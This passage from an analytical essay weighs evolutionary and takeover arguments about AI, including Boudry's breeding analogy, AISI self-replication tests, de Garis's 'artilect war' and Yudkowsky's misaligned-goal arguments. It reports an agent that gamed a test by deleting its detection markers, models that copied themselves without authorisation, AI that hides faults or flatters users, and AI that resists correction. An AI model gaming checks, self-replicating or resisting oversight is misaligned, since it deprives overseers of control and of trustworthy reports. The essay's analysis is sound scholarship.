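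Their chief objection is that farmers selected animals and plants for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge. Developers select AI for intelligence, and people can control other species because they are more intelligent. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have spent decades improving chess computers, which now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This example is weaker than it looks, because he and Friederich had themselves observed that a chess program has no model of itself or of its effects on the world, and they expect developers to want AI that has one.

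Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Under the Price equation, selection still changes the average of an unobserved trait h by Cov(w, h), so the trait spreads whenever it goes along with something the breeders reward. If developers favour models that users like, and users like flattery, models will become more flattering although nobody asked for it. Boudry describes current AI as obedient to the point of sycophancy and takes this as a sign of thorough domestication, but sycophancy is also an unwanted trait that breeding has produced. He and Friederich mention that potato breeders have similarly produced new varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

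Rare catastrophic failures are a further difficulty. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that these are hard to rule out because developers of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. After 10,000 perfect tests, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system a billion times a day, it could fail 300,000 times a day, a far larger problem than a farmer who misjudges a bull usually faces.

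A system that knows how people are selecting it might also hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about that, but a hidden trait can still spread alongside traits that people select for, as flattery does, without the system planning it.

Even breeders who see a danger may be unable to prevent it. Anyone can copy and alter an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Müller and colleagues object that this looks more like ecology than breeding. The original company may select for docility, but a social media platform may select for holding people's attention, and a criminal for getting past the filters.

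Boudry replies that breeding is still breeding when many people do it independently. Thousands of medieval farmers developed their crops without any central plan, and breeders with different tastes have produced very different dogs. If people breed AI for harmful purposes, he says, the harm comes from their intentions, as it does with addictive cigarettes.

That is a fair reply if the question is whether selection is blind, but Hendrycks's account requires only that competition leave companies no other choice. A manager who would like to keep human staff, but whose competitors have replaced theirs, chooses the AI system deliberately, yet he could not hold out for long. Whether markets usually leave people so little room depends on industries and laws, and evolutionary theory cannot settle it.

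### Evolutionary search under human goals

Some AI systems now improve by something close to natural selection. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, tests the results and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had derived from work published in 1969. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models and also shortened their training by about 1%, so it helped slightly in producing its own successors.

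The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, evolves AI agents that write code, including their own. The share of problems they solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, because the agents also become better at changing themselves. Boudry disagrees, since people chose the tests that decide which agents produce offspring, and no agent has reproduced outside them.

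Boudry is right about who set the goals, but the machine's designers also reported a case that supports his opponents. They asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) names several kinds of change in AI. Selection among existing models or agents is Darwinian. Change is Lamarckian when later models inherit what earlier ones learned, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire in life. Change is agent-directed when the agent itself decides where to search for improvements. Only this last kind takes decisions away from the people developing the AI, and they can still set the goals and limits of the search.

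Steels said in a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that he finds the Lamarckian part alarming because it is fast. AI does not have to wait for a lucky mutation. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, compares this to the way bacteria can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. An AI system might similarly work out what it needs to survive and then find code that provides it.

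Current AI has plenty of variation and a good deal of heredity, some of it faster than anything in biology. These systems don't support the claim that selection favours machines that look after themselves, because people designed the tests and scored the results. Programs that compete without such a test can evolve in ways nobody selected for. In Tierra, an experiment from the early 1990s, short programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared, followed by parasites of the parasites, though none of them ever left the computer.

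### Copying without people

Everyone in this dispute agrees that losing control of AI's reproduction would be dangerous, so it matters how close AI is to reproducing without help. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the skills this would take. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on simplified self-replication tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but judged that the models of that time were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

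The best models did well on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but according to AISI they struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The figures measure each skill separately. A model that lacks one of these skills probably can't replicate by itself, but AISI does not claim that a model with all of them could. Completing every stage is harder than completing any one of them. A model that passed each of five independent stages 60% of the time would complete the whole task about 8% of the time.

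Newer results are more worrying. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint that reports AI systems copying themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 preprint in which language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say evolution did not produce these abilities, but they think the abilities could allow a change from breeding to an ecosystem. They warn against confident estimates of how soon this might happen, partly because AI developers disclose so little.

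Copies form an evolving lineage only if they vary. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Regulators would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist in them, whether it has ways of varying, whether something selects among the variants, and whether it has access to the outside world. Rana and Singh point to an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run. Such an agent already has variation and persistence, so it would meet most of these criteria if it could also copy itself without permission.

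Software that spreads across the internet would still depend on people to make its chips and power stations, and people could repair, disconnect or replace the computers it uses. By Moravec's standard, such feral AI would not have taken over, although it might be very hard to remove. Boudry accepts Müller and colleagues' point that imperfect attempts to remove it would favour the variants best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

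He doubts that this would be the end of the world. People have fought computer viruses for decades, with neither side winning for good, and he expects obedient AI to help hunt down feral AI. He also says that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits in a footnote that our ancestors wiped out several species of large animals, but says that those animals had no clever allies. Feral AI might also keep some of the traits it was bred for. A reader of his essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them.

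The comparison with viruses supports Boudry only while defenders have time to respond. Computer viruses have been less intelligent than the people who fight them, and Boudry concedes that the comparison would not hold for a system that improved fast enough to win before anyone could react, though he considers this very implausible. Both sides want to restrict AI replication. Boudry says that agents which replicate in the wild should probably be banned, and Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI to stay under complete, centralised human control.

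### A new major transition in evolution

*Evolvable AI* is subtitled "Threats of a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in a 1995 book. They used it for a small number of changes in how living things store and pass on information. Often, units that had reproduced separately before the change could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Examples include the origin of chromosomes and the origin of animals from single cells.

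In the Hungarian institute's statement, Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans" if nobody acts. He is a leading authority on past evolutionary transitions, but evidence that AI is at the start of another has to come from AI, not from those earlier cases. He and his co-authors describe current systems as perhaps "just at the first steps".

A major transition could also happen without replacement. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of such transitions includes DNA taking over from RNA, but also the origin of complex cells, in which formerly separate organisms came to reproduce together. Szathmáry fears something more like a takeover, while the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) considers whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual.

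## De Garis's argument for a war over intelligent machines

Hugo de Garis, one of the two writers Pearce cited for the view that Pearce rejected, developed machines through artificial evolution. An Australian born in 1947, he trained in mathematics and theoretical physics, worked in the computer industry, and returned to university at forty for a doctorate in artificial intelligence in Brussels.

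De Garis's doctoral work was an early example of evolutionary search toward a goal set by a human. He took 16 artificial neurons, connected each one to itself and to all the others, and wrote the strengths of the 256 connections as a string of 2,048 ones and zeros. Each string produced a network that moved a pair of stick legs on a screen. A program measured how far the legs walked, copied the best strings with small random changes and deleted the rest. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walked quite well.

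In 1992 de Garis learned that a string of bits could rewire certain chips, and he realised that evolution could run directly in electronics. This idea became the field of evolvable hardware. At a laboratory in Japan, he promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. The engineer Michael Korkin built him the CAM-Brain Machine, which could evolve a network of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds and had room for about 75 million neurons in all. Four of the machines existed by early 2001, but de Garis admitted that he still had no brain to show. He later taught in Utah and in China, and retired in 2010.

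De Garis has told the story of the coming war in several versions. Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) summarised an early one from an interview with *Wired*, in which the builders of superintelligent machines flee into space and their enemies pursue them. "Artilect" is de Garis's contraction of "artificial intellect" and means a machine vastly above the human level. The fullest online version is a 2001 draft of his book *The Artilect War*, which was published in 2005. He also published a short essay in 2001, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, and presented a condensed version at the AGI-08 conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, in a paper also called *The Artilect War*.

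### From Moore's law to billions of dead

The argument has six premises.

1. **Computing will reach one bit per atom.** Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Both the draft and the paper extend the trend to about 2020, when a single atom would store a bit. An object the size of an apple contains about 10^24 atoms, a trillion trillion, so it could store 10^24 bits.
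2. **Machines will far outstrip the brain.** The paper credits the brain with 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections for each neuron and 10 bits a second for each connection, or 10^16 bits a second. If every atom in the apple-sized machine can switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 of a second), the machine handles 10^39 bits a second, which de Garis rounds up to 10^40. That is 10^24 times the figure for the brain.
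3. **Nobody can be sure how artilects would treat us.** The draft compares us to a mosquito on somebody's arm. It consists of a vast number of cells, each as intricate as a city, and no engineer could build one, but people swat it without a thought. Artilects might respect us as their parents, or they might regard us as pests.
4. **People will divide over whether to build them.** "Cosmists", from "cosmos", will want to. "Terrans", from the Latin for earth, will want to prevent it.
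5. **The Terrans will strike first.** According to the paper, they cannot afford to wait until artilects exist, because by then the machines would win any fight. The Cosmists will see this coming and arm themselves.
6. **The war will kill billions.** De Garis extends the death tolls of past wars to the late twenty-first century and calls the result "gigadeath".

The war is between human beings, so it can begin before any artilect exists. The two sides fight over the risk that artilects will exterminate humanity. In the draft, de Garis sees a grim irony in humanity almost wiping itself out to avoid the chance that machines would do so. Dangerous machines appear there mainly as a trigger. He imagines soldier robots out of control, or a network of machines that blackmails its programmers, and expects the public to demand a ban after such incidents.

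### How well the premises hold

Commercial memory did not reach one bit per atom in 2020 and still uses far more than one atom per bit. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but only in a very cold laboratory apparatus. Heat is another obstacle. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a machine that erased 10^39 bits a second would give off about 3 × 10^18 watts, more than ten times the sunlight that reaches Earth. De Garis knew that ordinary circuits this dense would explode, so he relies on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information but so far exists only in small experiments.

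High computing capacity also doesn't make a machine intelligent. The de Garis essay calls speed and size only prerequisites, and the paper notes that the supercomputers of 2008 came close to the brain's 10^16 bits a second without being intelligent by human standards. De Garis's own machine was as fast as 10,000 personal computers of the time, according to the profile *Hugo de Garis* on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. But its users had to specify exactly what a network should produce for each input, and nobody can write such a specification for getting on with other people. De Garis expected neuroscience to supply what was missing.

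The war does not depend on these enormous numbers, however. Machines need only become clever enough to frighten people.

The third premise is the strongest because it requires only that nobody can rule extermination out. A gap in intelligence does not by itself lead to extermination, since people swat mosquitoes because they bite and leave most other insects alone. De Garis supports the premise with an argument from his own field. An engineer who evolves a circuit needs to know how well it scores but not how it works, so evolution can produce things too complicated for anyone to design or predict. He expected builders to make artilects this way. Today's developers mostly train models by adjusting the weights step by step, without mutation and selection, but they also cannot tell how the resulting systems will behave just by examining their structure.

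De Garis supports his claim that people will divide into two camps with the votes he takes at his lectures. He expected about 10% of his listeners to be Cosmists, but the result is usually between 40% and 60%, and he concludes that such an even split will make the conflict more bitter. But people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity, they have just listened to an enthusiast, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis himself does not rely on the votes when he tells the story of the war. In the draft, he guesses that most people will side with the Terrans once the danger is close.

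De Garis also reports that most people, like him, feel strongly both ways about building artilects. This counts against his prediction of war, since people who are torn are less likely to join a campaign of extermination. According to the Goertzel profile, a world war would probably be more about religion, money and national pride than about artilects, with the dispute over AI mixed in.

The first strike depends on whether governments could enforce a ban. In the draft, nearly every country eventually forbids machines above a safe level of intelligence. War comes because the Cosmists evade the ban by setting up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, and the Terrans find out. De Garis says a ban would be very hard to police if people could build artilects in their basements. The most capable AI systems today come out of huge data centres full of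 specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a basement. While that remains true, a government that wants to stop the work has milder options than killing the people who do it. This might change if the necessary hardware became small and cheap.

The death toll is the weakest premise. The graph in the conference paper shows the Napoleonic Wars with 1 million dead, the First World War with 20 million, the Second with 50 to 100 million, and the artilect war with billions. The last entry is the forecast itself, so the trend rests on three wars. If we take 75 million for the Second World War and assume steady exponential growth, a war in 2090 would kill roughly 10 billion people, more than are now alive. The same curve gives over a billion dead for a war fought today, but the deadliest wars since 1945 have killed a few million each. The graph also leaves out the Taiping civil war in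 China, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s with far less advanced weapons than those of 1914.

A late twenty-first-century war could certainly kill billions, as a nuclear war could have at any time in the last several decades. We can infer from the weapons how bad a war might be, but very little about whether anyone will start one.

### The case for Cosmism

De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments, which appear in both the draft and the paper. The first is that human life is tiny beside a universe with a trillion trillion stars. The second is that building artilects could satisfy religious feelings without requiring belief in miracles. The third is that artilects would be gods of a kind and worth building for that reason, and the fourth is that striving is part of human nature. The last two are that industry will have too much money at stake to stop, and that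 the armed forces of the United States and China will each be afraid to let the other get ahead.

The arguments from industry and the military give reasons to expect that people will build artilects, but they do not show that people should. De Garis recognises the difference, and says in the draft that these two arguments will have their effect no matter how little energy Cosmists put into making them. Both resemble Hendrycks's account of competition.

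De Garis explains why he is a Cosmist with a story in the draft. A visitor with godlike technology comes to Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular creatures. There will be no plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. De Garis asks whether this is a tragedy, and expects us to say yes, even though multicellular creatures went on to eat bacteria in unimaginable numbers. He argues that a ban on artilects would be a tragedy of the same kind. We cannot imagine their equivalent of the Ninth Symphony, any more than a mouse can study general relativity.

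The story makes it harder to believe that evolution should stop with us, but it gives much less support to accepting human extinction as a result. Bacteria have no plans, no fear of death and no children they love, so a bacterium that an animal eats loses far less than a person would. Bacteria also survived the rise of animals, so their history is no precedent for extinction. And the visitor closes off the future for good, while people who refuse to build artilects this century leave the choice open to their descendants.

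De Garis's argument also needs a premise about the value of artilects relative to humans. In the draft, an artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings to a Cosmist. In the essay, where de Garis speaks for himself, the figure is a trillion trillion trillion. He does not derive either figure, though both look very much like his ratios of computing capacity. If capacity does not measure intelligence, it can hardly measure worth. Anyone who thinks, as Pearce does, that digital computers are not conscious has another reason to reject this valuation.

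De Garis has never been at ease with his own conclusion. In the draft he calls himself publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist. He would be proud to be known as the father of the artificial brain, but is horrified that history might call him the "father of gigadeath". The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he writes that he has lived with the consequences of genocide for years. In the essay he describes his position as "I'm both", but adds that human extinction would matter less to him than the failure to create artilects. He thought it too early to stop his research, because he expected the machines to do people far more good than harm for the next thirty years or so.

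### The cyborg as an "artilect in human disguise"

Many readers told de Garis that he had overlooked a way to avoid the war. If people added artificial components to their own brains, they could become artilects themselves, and there would be nobody left to fight. He calls such people Cyborgs. In the draft he mostly treats them as a branch of the Cosmists, partly to keep the story simple, but in the conference paper he makes them a third camp. In both he denies that Cyborgs would prevent the war. His reply is the strongest objection in his work to the symbiosis that Pearce hopes for.

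De Garis begins by estimating that, at one bit per atom, a grain of sugar has trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain. He then imagines a young mother who has such a grain added to her newborn baby's brain. Human thoughts now need only about a trillionth of the child's capacity, and the other 99.9999999999% is used for artilect thoughts. De Garis concludes that the mother has in effect killed her baby and is now holding an "artilect in human disguise".

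A later chapter describes an even greater disproportion. A few cubic centimetres of this material would fit into the skull with almost no change to its shape and would process 10^39 bits a second. The brain processes 10^16, so the human share would be one part in 10^23. Injecting a single cubic millimetre would add a thousand times less processing power, but the human share would still be negligible.

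If this is right, merging with machines is another way of being replaced by them. The human line would seem to continue, because parents would still have children with human faces, but almost nothing in those children's minds would be human.

The argument treats a part's share of the computation as its share of the person, and this fails for the human brain. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps to coordinate movement, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so by neuron count it would make up most of a person. A few people have been born without one. They tend to walk unsteadily and have trouble with speech, but they have thoughts, wishes and relationships, and nobody doubts that they are persons.

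A machine's share of the computation doesn't determine its share of the control either. A weather service's computers do nearly all of its calculations, but its staff still decide which forecasts to run. A grain that worked like those computers could vastly increase a child's powers of memory and calculation while leaving the child to decide how to use them.

De Garis has an answer to this, because he expects the implant to have aims of its own, which the cerebellum lacks. He writes in the draft that an artilect inside a human head would soon be frustrated by the body's limits and would probably want to shed it for something better. This argument is more serious than the one about the grain of sugar, and it does not depend on the implant having trillions of times the brain's capacity. An implant with a tenth of that capacity might push the person aside if it pursued its own goals, while an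 enormously powerful one without goals might remain a tool. Merging with a superior machine therefore does not remove the problem of controlling it, and the person has even less chance of switching it off when it is inside the skull.

De Garis imagines becoming an artilect the size of an asteroid and decides that his old self would be "drowned" in it. He says he might as well build the artilect from scratch and think of it as his child. But he limits this conclusion to changes that happen quickly. A slow change can be just as large without seeming like a death. An adult keeps almost nothing of what she thought at the age of two, yet we still say that she grew up. A newborn with a grain of sugar in its brain is the worst case for merging, because the baby has no settled character to carry over, no time to adapt and no say.

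Gradual change does not guarantee a good result. A person could agree to each small addition and end up as something she would have refused to become, like the masters in Butler's treatise who gradually become servants. Gradual change preserves continuity, which Pearce's word "metamorphosis" requires, but what people add and why determines whether it preserves what they care about.

De Garis also replies on political grounds that merging would prevent the conflict only if everyone converted at the same rate, which he thinks they obviously will not. He expects millions or billions of people to stay as they are. They would fear the Cyborgs as much as the artilects, and perhaps more, because they could not tell from a distance who was a Cyborg. The conference paper adds that as Cyborgs became more common in daily life, the Terrans' first strike would come sooner.

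This part of the argument holds even if the arithmetic proves nothing about identity, because it depends on what unmodified people believe. It also extends beyond electronics, since De Garis expects engineering and biology to meet at the molecular scale, merging the disputes over gene editing and artilects. He predicts that parents who chose a child with an IQ more than 100 points above their own would barely be able to talk with that child. He therefore thinks most parents will choose children close to the human norm, which poses a problem for Pearce's forecast of metamorphosis.

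How much hostility would follow is uncertain. De Garis points out that a patient with a pacemaker is already literally a Cyborg, and nobody fears pacemakers. People are likely to accept additions that restore health or that most of them can afford. The danger he describes is greatest if a small group gains a large advantage quickly, so it depends on price and speed as much as on human nature.

### Apocalypse, and the forecasts so far

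In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci reads de Garis's *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse. He compares popular books about robots and AI with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, which set two opposed forces against each other and promise a new world and purified bodies after the struggle. De Garis's story is similar in that two camps fight a last war over the coming of immortal gods. He would probably accept part of this reading, since in the draft he calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and says that he was deeply moved on the day the idea came to him.

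Geraci's reading helps explain the parts of the forecast for which de Garis gives little evidence, such as his sorting of every opinion into two sides and the sense that the outcome is fixed. It does not refute the forecast, because a prophecy that takes a religious form can still come true. In the draft, de Garis allows that the Terrans may win several wars, but he expects the Cosmists to win eventually and writes of "a kind of cosmic inevitability".

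In 2001 de Garis expected machines to clean our homes, look after our children and talk with us within about twenty years. He was right about the talking but, like Moravec, expected too much of household robots. In the draft he valued the future brain-building industry at about a trillion dollars a year. In the essay he predicted hundreds of trillions a year within ten to twenty years, which is several times the output of the world economy.

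De Garis was most wrong about how AI would develop. In the draft, he says it will take at least fifty years even to begin to make real achievements in artificial brains, because neuroscientists must first learn how the human brain works. Language models that converse fluently arrived in less than half that time, and their developers built them without such a theory.

In the draft, De Garis accepted a reader's objection that if machines improved fast enough, the question of whether they were hostile would be settled before the two camps had finished arguing. If only a few years separate the first signs of real machine intelligence from its explosive growth, he wrote, there will be no artilect debate and no artilect war, unless it is a war between artilects and people. He thought that five to ten years would be enough for the public and governments to act, and he expected them to have decades.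 So far there is a loud public argument about AI, but there are no Terran or Cosmist armies. The faster AI improves, the less his forecast of a war between human beings applies, and the more depends on what the machines would do.

De Garis remains torn between the two sides. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026) summarises a 90-minute interview with him, posted in June 2026. According to the summary, he treats current AI systems almost as intellectual companions, but doubts that people can guarantee lasting control over machines that keep improving themselves. He still admires the prospect of minds greater than ours and still thinks that they may destroy us.

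## Yudkowsky's argument that AI is dangerous without rebelling

De Garis expected people to go to war over intelligent machines before any existed. Yudkowsky, the other writer Pearce cited, was more concerned with what an intelligent machine would do once built. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research body in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Oxford University Press published his chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in a volume on global catastrophes. When Yudkowsky (2006) wrote the draft, he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

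Much of the chapter is about errors of prediction. Yudkowsky begins by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He also thought AI might be humanity's best protection against other disasters, which is why his title mentions both a positive and a negative factor.

### Human motives in other minds

The first error is anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human qualities in things that are not human. Yudkowsky explains it through evolution. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the others, only one individual in 1,024 (2^10) has all ten, so the adaptation almost never helps anyone. Complex adaptations can spread only if nearly everyone already has the parts they depend on. People therefore differ in details but share the same basic emotions, and they can predict one another by imagining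 themselves in the other's place. Our ancestors never met a powerful intelligence that they could not predict this way.

People keep using the method even when they know better. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told one group of volunteers stories about God and another group similar stories about Uncomp, an imaginary computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. Volunteers who firmly believed that God can attend to many things at once still retold the stories as if he dealt with them one at a time. The Uncomp group made the same kind of mistake, though less often.

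Yudkowsky's favourite example is the old magazine cover on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and forgot to ask whether an insect would. An insect that likes hard shells also has no reason to make itself prefer soft skin, so the artist can't defend the picture by saying that an advanced insect would do so. Similarly, learning that it is a servant would give a computer a new belief, but that belief would make it resentful only if it were already disposed to object to being a servant. A writer who admits that a computer starts without resentment therefore can't assume that it will become resentful once it understands its position.

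Yudkowsky adds that possible minds vary far more than human ones, so two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* gives the example of a mind design with a billion yes-or-no choices, which would allow 2^1,000,000,000 different minds. A single exception would disprove a claim about all of them, so "AIs will rebel" and "AIs will be kind" are both very doubtful as general statements.

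However, we cannot infer which minds people will build from the number of possible minds. The blogger segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this to a theorem about search methods. Averaged over all possible problems, any two methods do equally well, yet some work much better in practice because the problems people want to solve resemble one another. Engineers do not pick minds at random either. The philosopher Colin Allen made a similar point in his commentary on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a shorter version of the argument published in the same volume as Pearce's essay. Allen wrote that engineers, like evolution, modify designs they have inherited.

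The variety of possible minds therefore supports only the conclusion that we cannot infer a mind's motives from its intelligence alone. This undermines a general prediction that AI will revolt, but it is not enough to establish that AI is dangerous.

### From "could" to "would"

Yudkowsky calls the next error the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of them, without explaining why the superintelligence would want to bake them.

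His first serious example is the robot revolt. People conclude that we should not build a sufficiently powerful AI because it could overcome all human resistance and wipe us out, but they don't ask why it would decide to do that. Hopeful predictions have the same gap. An AI that could save millions of lives with new medicines would not necessarily make them, and one that could do every job better than people would not necessarily take those jobs. Allen therefore read the fallacy as a warning against both utopian and dystopian forecasts.

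Many people told Yudkowsky that a friendly AI was impossible because a clever enough machine would rewrite its own program to escape any constraint. He replies that being able to change its goals would not give it a motive to do so. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. An AI that really wanted people to flourish would likewise have a reason to protect that goal. People who expect a machine to throw off its makers' rules assume that the rules restrain its real wishes, as a prison restrains a prisoner's.

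Yudkowsky then tries to do without the human notion of a motive. He defines an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities and so has coherent effects on the world. For example, if a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where they will arrive. Someone can similarly predict the outcome of a chess program's game without predicting its moves or supposing that it enjoys winning. Natural selection also counts as an optimization process, though it has no mind.

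If an AI is good at steering the world towards a target, the danger depends on what the target is and what else happens as the AI pursues it. Yudkowsky warns against announcing either that AIs will attack with "marching robot armies" or that they will cure cancer. He wants people to work out how to build one particular system that they have good reason to expect will have beneficial effects.

The definition fits some systems better than others. A program that searches for winning chess moves has an obvious target. A language model that writes a poem for one person and corrects the spelling of another does not obviously steer the world toward any particular outcome, although an AI agent that works for days on a single task comes closer to fitting the definition.

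### Fermi's atomic pile

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI might improve abruptly. People learn and invent, but they have never redesigned their own brains, and the way natural selection works has hardly changed in billions of years. An AI that could redesign itself might set off Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answers doubts about the explosion's speed with a comparison from nuclear physics.

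In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from the atom "moonshine". By late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team was stacking graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and these can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

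The last control rod was a strip of wood covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, the team drew it out a little at a time, and after each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing, and it did.

Yudkowsky compares k, the average number of events that each event causes, to the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI makes possible. One event leads to k^n events in the nth round. He contrasts a k of 0.9994, which reduces the activity to about a quarter of one per cent of its starting level after 10,000 rounds, with a k of 1.0006, which multiplies it about 400 times. A tiny, gradual change in k can therefore decide whether the process dies out or explodes.

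*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* returns to this example. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fermi stopped at a k of 1.0006. The radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold. The rise was this slow because the reaction could not grow without the small share of neutrons that come out seconds after a nucleus splits. If k had been another 0.65% higher, the reaction would have grown without them, too fast for anyone to stop. Fermi knew where that limit was, but nobody understands AI nearly as well.

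The comparison shows that an abrupt change can have a gradual cause, but it isn't evidence that AI research has such a threshold. One uranium nucleus splits much like another, so k does not fall just because many have already split. In AI research, k could fall, for example from 1.0006 to 0.9, if better designs become harder to find, and Good's argument has the same weakness.

Yudkowsky's second precedent is human evolution. By his figures, our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and our prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, is about six times as large. Selection pressure did not suddenly increase, yet our ancestors went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. A modest change in a brain can evidently have enormous effects, though much of the progress from caves to skyscrapers came from culture, with little change in the brain.

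Yudkowsky does not predict exactly how fast AI will improve. He thinks sharp jumps are probable, and argues that people should prepare for them even without being sure they will happen. Methods that would keep a fast-improving AI safe should also work on a slow one, while methods that assume years of gradual correction could fail disastrously if the AI improved in a week. This is sensible advice about safety margins, but it is not evidence that AI will improve quickly.

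Speed also matters. Yudkowsky sees no physical obstacle to a mind like ours that runs a million times faster, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. He imagines it using the time to design machines that build things molecule by molecule. It would order the first parts from laboratories and have its own manufacturing system within about a week. He admits that he invented this scenario and that no such manufacturing exists. His argument requires some fast way of acting on the world, but not necessarily this one.

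### A goal slightly wrong

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of mistake that could lead well-meaning builders to give a powerful AI a harmful goal. In a philosophical failure, the builders give the AI the goal they intended, but the goal is a bad one. His example is a programmer who makes an AI establish communism, or any other favourite political system, because he expects it to make people happy. The AI would then have to keep the system even after learning that it makes them miserable.

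In a technical failure, the AI pursues something other than what its builders intended. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he says may be apocryphal, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted photographs it had never seen, but failed when the army tried it. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

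He applies this to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001), who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and gestures, and to value it above everything else. While the machine is weak, helping people may be its only way to get more smiles, so the goal looks right. A superintelligent machine with the same training might find that tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces satisfy the goal equally well, and fill the galaxy with them.

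Hibbard answered that the tank story does not apply to learning by reward in general. He later proposed that people also teach the machine what happiness is by agreeing or disagreeing with its judgements. That would help with errors people can see. But Yudkowsky points out that a machine whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied with anything.

In Yudkowsky's argument, an AI doesn't have to dislike people to be dangerous. In his best-known sentence on the subject, he writes that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it can use your atoms for something else. Similarly, a company that drains a marsh to build houses kills the frogs there without having anything against them. If an AI's goal gives no weight to people and takes more matter and energy than they can spare, the AI will kill them just by pursuing it.

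In Yudkowsky's argument, an AI doesn't need to resent people or want freedom to be dangerous. He expects a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal to resist attempts to correct it, and probably to win. But an AI whose goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible would resist because a new goal would mean fewer faces. Unlike a slave who wants freedom, it would let people switch it off if that somehow produced more of them.

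*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of the 2025 supplement, accepts that AI may destroy us but rejects the idea that overworked, unpaid AI systems will turn on humanity in revenge. It also rejects the opposite error of imagining a machine that destroys us without knowing what it is doing, like a runaway lawnmower. A superintelligence would know very well what people wanted, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that it would not care.

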